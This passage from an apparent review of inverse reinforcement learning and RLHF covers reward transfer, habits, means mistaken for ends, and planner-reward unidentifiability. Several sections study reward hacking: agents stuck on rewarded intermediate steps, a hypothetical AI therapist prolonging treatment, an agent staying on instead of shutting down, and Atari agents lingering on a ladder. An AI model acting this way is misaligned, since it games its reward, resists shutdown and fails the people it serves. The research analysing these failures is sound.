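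Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in one setting transfers approximately to settings that are close to it. They limit how large the rewards can be, so a small change in the dynamics can do only limited harm. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, which is why they find that even a slight change in dynamics can lead to the worst possible error.

The guarantees are very loose. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for the standard model of a noisy agent contains a factor of 4¹², or nearly 17 million, so it is useful only if the data are almost perfect. In practice, the angle still predicted well how the reward would transfer. In a simulated grid, the learner watched one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind, then was tested in a south wind, or with no wind and relabelled actions. When the winds during learning were stronger,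 the angle was wider and the reward transferred better.

### Letting the learner pick the next setting

Villin and colleagues present a method for choosing settings, with guarantees for limited data. In each round, the learner picks one of several possible dynamics, observes the expert there and updates its estimate of the reward. The learner is given the features of a situation that might matter to the expert, and has to estimate the weight of each.

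Suppose the cyclist loses m for each pound she spends and e for each ride, and that she chooses a little noisily. With a £4 fee, how often she rides depends on 4m − e. Raising m by 1 and e by 4 leaves this number unchanged, so watching her at £4 can't reveal m and e separately, however many mornings we observe. If the fee drops to 50p, her choices depend on 0.5m − e, and the same change lowers that number by 3.5. Villin and colleagues call the directions in which a setting is informative its *identifiable subspace*. At either fee the subspace is a single line, and the two lines together span every combination of m and e.

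A setting can also be informative in principle but hardly so in practice. At a fee of £20 she would ride almost every day whether her weights were slightly higher or lower, and the learner would need a great many mornings to notice a difference. To measure this, the researchers use the curvature of the value function,

H_P(θ) = ∇²V*_P(θ),

where θ now stands for the list of weights and V*_P(θ) for the best value the expert can expect under dynamics P. The first derivative of this value is the amount of each feature that the expert expects to collect. The second derivative therefore measures how much its behaviour would change if its weights changed. High curvature in some direction means that a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along it, and zero curvature means that no number is.

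The curvature of each setting depends on the weights the learner is trying to find, so the learner can't start by choosing the setting with the most curvature in the directions it knows least about. Villin and colleagues therefore divide the task into two phases. In a warm-up, the learner tries each setting on the menu in turn until its estimate of the weights is roughly right. After that, it uses the estimate to calculate how much each setting would add to what it already knows, and picks the one that would add most.

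They prove that after n rounds the loss from using the learned reward is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, even in the worst setting on the menu. The rate depends on how many independent directions the menu can reveal, not on how many settings it contains, so adding near-copies of existing settings lengthens only the warm-up. For a setting that isn't on the menu, the loss may include a further term for directions that no available setting reveals, and more demonstrations can't reduce it. For example, an employer who could vary only the parking fee would never learn how the cyclist feels about hills.

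The experiments used simulated experts. In one experiment, the menu held 10 randomly generated settings with 20 states each, and the researchers tested the result on 1,000 new settings. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In an evenly varied menu, every setting differs from the others by about the same amount, while an uneven menu mixes similar settings with ones unlike the rest.

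| Method | Evenly varied menu | Unevenly varied menu |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, settings chosen actively without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, settings chosen actively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, settings taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one setting only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one setting only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward from one setting did worse than copying the expert's policy. In this test, rewards transferred better than policies only when the learner had seen the expert in several settings. Better transfer is the usual argument for learning rewards. Actively choosing which settings to observe helped most with the uneven set of settings, where taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

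The figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a second experiment, with 100 small mazes. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, but the proof doesn't apply to this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues suspect that their theory requires a longer warm-up than the learner needs.

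The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, so the learner can infer that the expert values all the squares it can reach equally.

### Estimating the reward with its destination in mind

Usually a learner first estimates the reward from the expert's setting and then plans with it in the new one, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the equations for both settings together. When the learner fits the expert's setting imperfectly, a correction in the joint equations cancels the main effect of this misfit on the new plan. The correction does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics of either setting.

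The method was tested on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the expert's setting and 25,000 from the new one. Joint estimation reduced the squared error in the estimated values of treatments from 5.4 to 3.2, and of patients' states from 83 to 6.7. The treatment policy hardly improved, because the more accurate values seldom changed which treatment looked best. Its shortfall from the best policy went from 0.171 to 0.168.

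Joint estimation also doesn't identify the true reward. Hao and colleagues watch the expert in only one setting, so they have to choose among the rewards that fit, which they do by fixing in advance the reward for giving no treatment. If that choice is wrong, the method can estimate the wrong reward very accurately.

### What a habit does to these methods

All of this work assumes that one reward function applies in every setting and that the learner knows how the person's choices depend on it, whether she chooses optimally or with a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the relevant features. That assumption fails if the person cares about something the engineer left out. Habits don't change her reward function, but they break the assumption about her choices, because what she does in the new setting depends on what she used to do in the old one.

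Suppose the agent in the corridors has turned left so often that it keeps doing so for a while after the wall moves. The learner sees it go left in both mazes and, assuming that it is optimal, reverses the second inequality:

x ≥ 0.19y + 0.171.

If R is neutral, the learner must now conclude that the agent likes being in L at least 0.171 times as much as reaching the goal. The stored-advantage reward, which the altered maze was supposed to rule out, fits both observations. We would expect this if a habit is a stored value, as Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed, because the agent would then be acting on much the same out-of-date numbers.

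Villin and colleagues allow for imperfect experts, but only if a single reward close to the true one explains what the expert does in every setting. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task or more erratic than the learner assumed. It may not cover someone who turns left by habit in a maze that resembles one she knows, but plans her route in a maze that doesn't. Rolland and colleagues accept that people don't fit their model of a noisy agent. They suggest that a learner could watch one person whose environment changes over time, as long as she adapts to each change, which a person acting from habit fails to do.

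An experimenter could check for this by varying the order of the settings. In these models, a person's behaviour in the altered maze doesn't depend on whether she has seen the original. If people who have practised in the original maze turn left more often in the altered one than newcomers who know its layout equally well, the difference can't come from the reward that the methods assume they share.

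A learner that can't run such a comparison has to decide which part of the record to trust. Early choices are very informative after a house move, but they may mislead the learner if the cues haven't changed. When the parking fee ends and the bicycle is still in the hall, the cyclist's first weeks may mostly show her old routine, so her later choices are the better guide.

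## Choices that reveal means as well as ends

Many AI systems learn what people want by asking them to compare options, rather than by watching them act. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees two options, such as short clips of a robot or answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward function that explains many such choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised RLHF in 2017. The method usually assumes that the person adds up the reward within each option and ignores whatever would come afterwards.

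People seldom choose like that. Someone buying a car thinks about how well it will age. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue that learners therefore mistake means for ends. For example, suppose that eating ice cream is worth 3 to Alice and eating vegetables is worth 1, but she expects vegetables to bring better health, worth a further 4. She compares 5 with 3 and takes the vegetables. An assistant that assumes she considered only the eating will conclude that she enjoys vegetables more, by 2. It will cook them more often instead of looking for a healthy ice cream, which would be worth 7 to her.

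### Two models of the same choice

The paper uses a model of choice from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Suppose a person watches a clip, h, that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. She gives it the score

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The terms in r are the rewards along the way, and V(s_T) is the reward she expects from the last state onward, including the reward for being there. Marklund and Van Roy call this sum the *bootstrapped return*. She picks h over another clip, h′, with probability

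σ(score of h − score of h′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

With a difference of 2, Alice would pick the vegetables about 88 per cent of the time.

The standard learner uses the same formula for the probability, but it scores the clip as

r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) + … + r̂(s_T),

where r̂ is the reward function it is trying to fit. This score has no term for the future.

The consequence is easiest to see with the shortest possible clips. Suppose both start in s₀ and last one step, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The reward for s₀ cancels, so the person's choice depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). The learner has to explain it with r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). Given unlimited comparisons, it can match her choice probabilities exactly, and it does so only if the two differences are equal. If a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other, then

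r̂ = V + a constant.

The learner has found the value function and stored it as the reward. With longer clips, it finds a mixture of the value function and the reward. The proof holds whatever the person expects, so if Alice is wrong about which foods are healthy, the learned reward will include her mistake too.

Fu and colleagues' method required a similar chain of links between states to recover a reward from demonstrations. The links helped in that case because the learner had a separate term to absorb the value function. Standard preference learning has no such term, so the anticipated reward becomes part of the learned reward.

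### An agent that stops halfway

A learner that rewards useful steps can be harmful, even though it encourages an agent to do what a person would do on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example with three states. In the *common* state, the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. It then reaches the *instrumental* state, where it earns −1. From there it can stay or move to the *terminal* state, which earns a large reward, M, and sends it back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

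Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that keeps moving spends on average 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 19 in those 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do.

Suppose the learner gets everything right except that it scores the instrumental state at +1. A full round then appears to earn 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 1 per step. An agent trained on these scores stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

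If ε is 1/15, the same error does no harm. A round now takes 17 steps on average and appears to earn 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, which is more than 1, so the agent keeps moving. A lemma in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the exact threshold. If the learner scores the common state at 0 and the terminal state at M, the agent gets stuck once the score of the instrumental state exceeds εM/(1 + ε). This threshold is about 0.2 when ε is 1/100 and 1.25 when ε is 1/15.

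One-step comparisons lead to a much bigger error than a score of +1. The table shows the true rewards and the value function, counted from the common state.

| State | True reward | Value, ε = 1/100 | Value, ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 18.9 |

A learner that stores these values as rewards makes the instrumental state almost as rewarding as the terminal one. The agent can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, and it gets stuck there in both settings. With ε at 1/15, this would happen for any M above about 1.08.

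The agent can get stuck even when the learned reward is only partly made up of the value function. Suppose the learned reward gives weight β to the value function and 1 − β to the true reward. With M at 20, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 6 per cent when ε is 1/100, or about 13 per cent when ε is 1/15. The paper proves that for any fixed β, however small, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

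In the corridors, a learner that stored advantages did well until the wall moved. Here the agent fails even in the setting where the person made the choices. Potential shaping subtracts the bonus for a state when the agent leaves it. A reward equal to the value function is never subtracted, so the agent gains by lingering in high-value states.

### Where the error is likely to matter

The example suggests that a setting is sensitive to this error when it has two properties. Some states offer high reward but cannot be visited often. Others have high value and are easy to visit often, but give a reward well below average. Raising ε from 1/100 to 1/15 weakened the first property, because the agent could return to the terminal state sooner.

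The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function fitted to choices between transcripts of such sessions would probably reward these short abstentions. A cured patient needs no more sessions and so brings no more reward. The system could therefore score highest by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

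Shutting down an agent could go wrong in the same way. If a person wants the agent to switch itself off, she will prefer clips in which it takes steps towards doing so, and the learner may reward those steps. The agent can't collect this reward once it is off, so it gets more by repeating the steps and staying on.

Both cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect the problem to be much more general, but also expect real learned rewards to rarely be a neat weighted average of reward and value.

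In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, using reward functions learned from people's judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once, but it could collect reward on the top rung repeatedly. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him.

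*Montezuma's Revenge* was notoriously hard for agents of that period, so getting stuck there proves little by itself. A video of the agent alongside its learned reward is stronger evidence, because the reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder. The second game is less clear, because the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. The learner may also have rewarded near misses, which is a different mistake.

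### Learning the expectations too

Marklund and Van Roy supply the missing term by having the learner fit two functions to the person's choices, r for reward and V for anticipated reward. The learner then trains the agent on r alone. For example, a chess player may like clips in which her side captures the queen only because she expects the capture to help her win. The learner can represent the capture's usefulness in V and keep winning as the only reward in r.

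The learner doesn't need to know the person's beliefs, which may be false. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge of a grid. Clip B takes two steps and ends nearer the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. Someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, will prefer A. The learner can explain both choices with the same reward for treasure and a different V for each person.

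Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but only one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. When the researchers gave anticipated reward more influence on the choices, learning slowed considerably.

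Learning r also requires clips that differ in what happens before the end. If all the clips are single steps from a shared starting state, and reward depends only on the state, r cancels from every comparison. The learner can then fit V perfectly even though the comparisons contain no information about r.

The learner doesn't need to know the person's beliefs, but the person must imagine the future in one consistent way, so that V stays the same from one comparison to the next. The supporting theorem also assumes that she thinks the effects of any clip eventually wear off, which rules out choices she expects to leave her permanently better or worse off. Both r and V must depend on states that the learner can observe. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, notes that a person may attach rewards to her own mental picture of a situation, which the learner would then have to work out too.

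### How people actually compare clips

In 2022, Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed a rival model in which people judge decisions. A person scores a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret is the negative of the summed advantages. If the person's beliefs are correct and each action has only one possible result, regret and bootstrapped return rank clips from the same starting state identically. The rankings differ when she is wrong about where an action leads. Under the regret model, she credits the action with the result she expected, whereas under the bootstrapped return model, she looks at where the robot actually ended up.

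Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each kind of learner, given unlimited comparisons, would find a reward that matches the person's preferences. For the two regret rows, they assume the learner knows the true dynamics.

| How the person compares clips | Learner assumes reward only | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes reward plus anticipated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Yes | Not always | Yes |
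| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes, in that setting | Yes, in that setting | Yes, in that setting |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus anticipated reward | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The last column is the safest, but it doesn't help with people who judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs. Even when their beliefs are correct, the learner with the extra term may put the advantages into r and leave V at zero. Such a reward may fail once the dynamics change, as in the corridors.

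It is not yet clear which row describes real people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites Knox and colleagues' finding that regret predicts people's choices between short clips better than summed reward does. This is evidence against the first row, but it doesn't decide between regret and bootstrapped return. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised controlled study showing that people's feedback reflects their misconceptions about how an environment works, which standard methods can mistake for preferences. Both lower rows predict this. An experiment could separate the two by showing people actions with unexpected results and checking whether they credit the action or the result.

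Other work also brings expectations into the model of choice. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. They train language models on a form of regret and report consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data. But their method improves the policy directly, so it doesn't produce a separate reward function to use in a new setting. The model in *SP3O* (2026) falls between summed reward and regret, and counts the value of a clip's last state and action. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider what people believe about the agent's abilities. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't climb may see no promise in a clip that ends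 at the foot of a ladder.

Marklund and Van Roy's model has not become standard. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still describes summed reward and regret as the two mainstream options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) study whether researchers can get people to choose in the way the learner already assumes, instead of changing the learner's assumptions to fit people's choices.

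### Comparing options with the same future

An experimenter can also remove anticipated reward from the comparison by pairing clips that end in the same state. V(s_T) is then the same for both clips and cancels, whatever the person believes about the future. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, using only such pairs sped up learning, most of all when anticipated reward strongly influenced the choices.

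Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use whole journeys that begin and end in the same state for a similar reason. The disadvantage is that when someone prefers one long journey to another, it is hard to tell which of the many steps caused the preference.

For Alice, the equivalent is a choice between two meals that she believes are equally good for her. If she picks the ice cream, the assistant learns that she was eating vegetables for her health. But the two meals must also match in every other consequence she expects. If the ice cream costs more, she may turn it down to save money, and the assistant will again conclude that she prefers the taste of vegetables.

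## A person whose rationality is unknown

A woman sets out for lunch on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use walks like this one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to show how much a learner's conclusion depends on what it assumes about how people plan. The woman never reached the café, and if she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Her route was a mistake whichever lunch she prefers, so the learner has to decide what kind of mistake she made before it can infer her preference.

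The usual assumption is that people mostly take the better action and sometimes err at random. After a few such lunches, a learner that assumes this will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, because she usually ends up eating them.

Suppose instead that she is *present-biased*. In Evans and colleagues' version, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k is the strength of the bias. Let k be 1, and let a doughnut be worth 4 to her and lunch at the café 7. At the start, the closer doughnut shop is five steps away, the second is six and the café is eight. The three options count for 4/6 = 0.67, 4/7 = 0.57 and 7/9 = 0.78, so she sets off for the café. One step from the second shop, the doughnut counts for 4/2 = 2 and the café lunch, now three steps away, for only 7/4 = 1.75, so she goes into the shop even though she values the café lunch nearly twice as much.

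A learner that accounts for this bias can infer a lot from a single walk. With the doughnut's value fixed at 4, the café lunch must be worth between 6 and 8. If it were worth less than 6, she would have gone to the closer shop, and if it were worth more than 8, she would have walked past the second one.

This woman is *naive* because she doesn't foresee her own weakness. A *sophisticated* planner does, and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for both types, along with a range of tastes, beliefs and noise levels. They applied it to three lunches by the same person, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café, which she reached by a detour. Under this model, the probability that she prefers the café was 0.59. Under a version without present bias, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the detour was attributed to noise. If a noodle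 bar on that road had closed without her knowing, she may instead have been heading there and then settled for the café.

The model treats the discounting as a fault in her planning and the undiscounted value of each lunch as what she wants. Her walks alone don't justify that distinction. She might instead want doughnuts whenever they are close and vegetables whenever they aren't, and act sensibly on what she wants at the time.

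### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this kind of freedom has no limit. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner includes everything about how she turns wants into actions, such as her skill, biases and habits. The learner observes only her behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it has perfect information about π and the setting, so it can already predict what she will do in every state. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if together they produce π.

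Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This ignorance can lead an assistant to serve a person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an assistant that doesn't know which reward function to serve. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

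Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What her actions become |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Habits with no wants behind them |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Things she wants for their own sake |
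| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does in each state, 0 for anything else | Things she dislikes but does anyway |

The first two pairs take two explanations of the cyclist's ride to their extremes. In the indifferent pair, everything she does is habit, and in the greedy pair, everything she does is a terminal preference. Neither pair can represent an instrumental response, because neither planner looks ahead. A household robot that accepted the greedy pair would try to keep her doing exactly what she does now, while one that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

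A further pair reverses her wants and keeps all their detail. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman values the café lunch at 7 and the doughnut at 4, and is biased toward whatever is close. A second woman who values them at −7 and −4, and who has the same bias but plans to get what she dislikes, would walk the same route. A robot that mistook the first woman for the second would steer her away from both foods.

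### A person made wholly of habits

The indifferent planner resembles the value-free habits that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed, but it goes far beyond any habit that psychologists have found. A policy covers every state, so the thrifty cyclist's policy includes taking the car on the first morning of free parking. The indifferent planner reproduces this as a habit, although she has never had a chance to practise it.

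The devalued food test depends on excluding such habits, because a rat with a ready-made habit of leaving the lever alone whenever pellets are sickening would also appear goal-directed. Psychologists can reject this explanation because habits need repetition, and the rat has never faced the lever while disliking the food. That is a good reason, but it is an assumption about planners that psychologists bring to the test from other knowledge of how animals learn.

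### More settings, or simpler explanations

Amin and Singh's experimenter could find an optimal agent's reward by watching the agent in enough settings. But more settings may not help if nobody knows how the agent plans. The first theorem still applies, because one can treat all the settings as one large setting and the agent's behaviour in them as a single policy.

Requiring that a person plan in the same way everywhere doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that a perfect planner with one reward function behaves in every task exactly like a perfectly self-defeating planner with the negative of it. In the corridors, the agent that wanted the goal switched from left to right after the wall moved. An agent that hated the goal and always did what was worst for itself would have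 switched too.

The self-defeating agent sounds contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simpler pairs would solve the problem. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Applying the planner to the reward in a compatible pair produces the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because each can be built from it with short instructions. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million bits and the instructions for each conversion take at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100. Reversing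 a pair also takes only a short instruction, little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair most people would recognise as right to be considerably longer, because it would have to record the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and a full account would need to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would also depend on judgements about what counts as irrational, which people disagree about. If the policy doesn't already contain this information, the right pair needs extra bits to store it, and a learner that prefers short programs will choose a degenerate pair instead.

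Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, and that the degenerate and reversed pairs are compatible with the policy. Their results about complexity are semi-formal when applied to real people, because they hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one with short conversions. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character long. The claim that the right pair is more complex is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments.

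Pairs of similar complexity can still have very different probabilities. A learner that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit will treat a difference of 20 bits as odds of about a million to one. Two pairs of about a million bits each could easily differ by that much and still count as similarly complex. So although the results show that such a learner has no good reason to expect the shorter program to be the right one, they don't show that it would be undecided between a reward function and its reverse.

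The shortest program for the woman's policy may well contain something like planning. In the indifferent pair, that whole program counts as the planner and the reward is empty. This suggests examining how she reaches her decisions as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds two kings, with a third king and a pair of tens among the shared cards. Only four tens would beat her, but her opponent has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet, which is consistent with two opposite preferences. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

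If the player were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculates from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, provided the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean. With a human player, the observer would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents the cards.

### Taking planners from psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a learner can make progress with modest assumptions about planners and rewards. Evans and colleagues take their assumptions from psychology and allow only a few kinds of planner, so behaviour can be evidence against some of them. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) works out which choices would refute the naive planner model. Suppose the woman turns into a street with a café and a doughnut shop instead of one with a noodle bar and a bakery. If she is naive, she expects to carry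 out her plan, so she must prefer the lunch she has in mind to anything in the other street. If she chooses the other street the next day, no fixed ranking of the four lunches fits both choices, so either she isn't a naive planner or her tastes have changed.

A wrong model of how a person plans can do more harm than random error. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that attributes everything to present bias might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when the student worked them only to submit the paper. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

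If the learner knows the bias, it can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in another. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the learner can't infer anything about them from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

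### Learning how a person plans

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans. They simulated people with different biases in a grid where moves sometimes failed. Some were present-biased, some over- or underestimated the chance of a failed move, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The learner was a neural network that could represent many ways of planning.

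One approach assumes that each person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and adds one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the learner is given the person's reward function for some tasks, learns her planner from them, and uses that planner to infer her rewards in the others. In the second, it is given none of her rewards but assumes she is close to optimal, and fits the planner and the rewards together. Either further assumption excludes the self-defeating planner.

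Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But a neural network can only approximate planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit, so a learner with an exact planner and slightly wrong assumptions about the person's biases did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what psychologists already know about biases.

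Both versions may be hard to apply to real people. Someone may plan well at work but badly when choosing lunch, so a planner learned from one kind of task may not fit another. A person's reward is also hard to know for certain, even in a task designed to fix it. In the devalued food experiments, people who kept pressing may have wanted to save the crisps for later or to get a high score.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

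Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) answer this question for the three standard models of an agent: one that is optimal, one that is Boltzmann-rational, and one that values unpredictability. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and assumes one of these models while the person follows some other rule. The looser of their two standards requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one in the setting where the learner watched the person. The stricter standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

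| What the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None; it can fail even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational agent | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Agent that values unpredictability | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

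The Boltzmann-rational model requires the least knowledge of a person's mistakes. On the looser standard, the learner doesn't need to know how often the woman makes mistakes or which ones she tends to make, as long as the best action is her most frequent choice in every situation. Systematic bias violates this condition. When she is one step from the doughnut shop, she usually goes in, although by her own full valuation she should walk on.

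A weak habit would not mislead the learner. Suppose habit makes the cyclist ride on a share h of mornings, and on the rest she thinks about it and nearly always chooses well. If driving is now better for her, she will still drive on most days as long as h is well below one half. But if h is 0.8, she will ride on at least 80 per cent of mornings, and the learner will wrongly conclude that riding is best for her.

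None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the dynamics or about how strongly the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Both results concern exact agreement, however. Skalse and Abate expect that a small mistake about the dynamics or discounting would usually leave the best policies similar, but their theorems don't cover that case.

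*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no standard with a distance from 0 to 1, like the one in the theorems about changed dynamics. A reward function and its reverse are the maximum distance apart.

### What people assume about each other

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. The first theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about planners and rewards that they didn't get from observation alone.

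Evans and colleagues tested whether people's explanations of the lunch walks match their model's. They showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested that the woman liked the café, then either her walk to the doughnut shop or her detour to the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, for example that she didn't know about the closer shop. A further 50 people judged the three lunches, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Still, if people had just counted lunches, most would have said she preferred doughnuts.

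Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *inverse planning*. The observer considers how likely the action would be for each possible goal, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action, setting) ∝ P(action | goal, setting) × P(goal).

Some psychologists think infants already do something similar. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of the infants did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the experiment in 2002, but for some infants the adult pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. Only 3 of those 14 infants (21 per cent) copied the head action, compared with 9 of the 13 (69 per cent) who had seen her hands free. The infants in both groups also used their hands to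 switch on the lamp.

Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants expect people to use the most efficient means available. If the adult's hands are busy, her head is the best tool she has, but if her hands are free, she must have some reason to use her head. Suppose an observer initially gives a 10 per cent chance that using the head matters in some way. When her hands are busy, the adult would use her head whether or not it matters, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. When her hands are free, suppose she would use her head with probability 0.9 if it matters and 0.05 if it doesn't. Seeing her use it then raises the chance that it matters to about 67 per cent.

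Later studies got conflicting results. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) replicated the original finding and added new conditions. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely) found the effect again when the adult looked at the infants and spoke to them. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) found no difference between the two groups.

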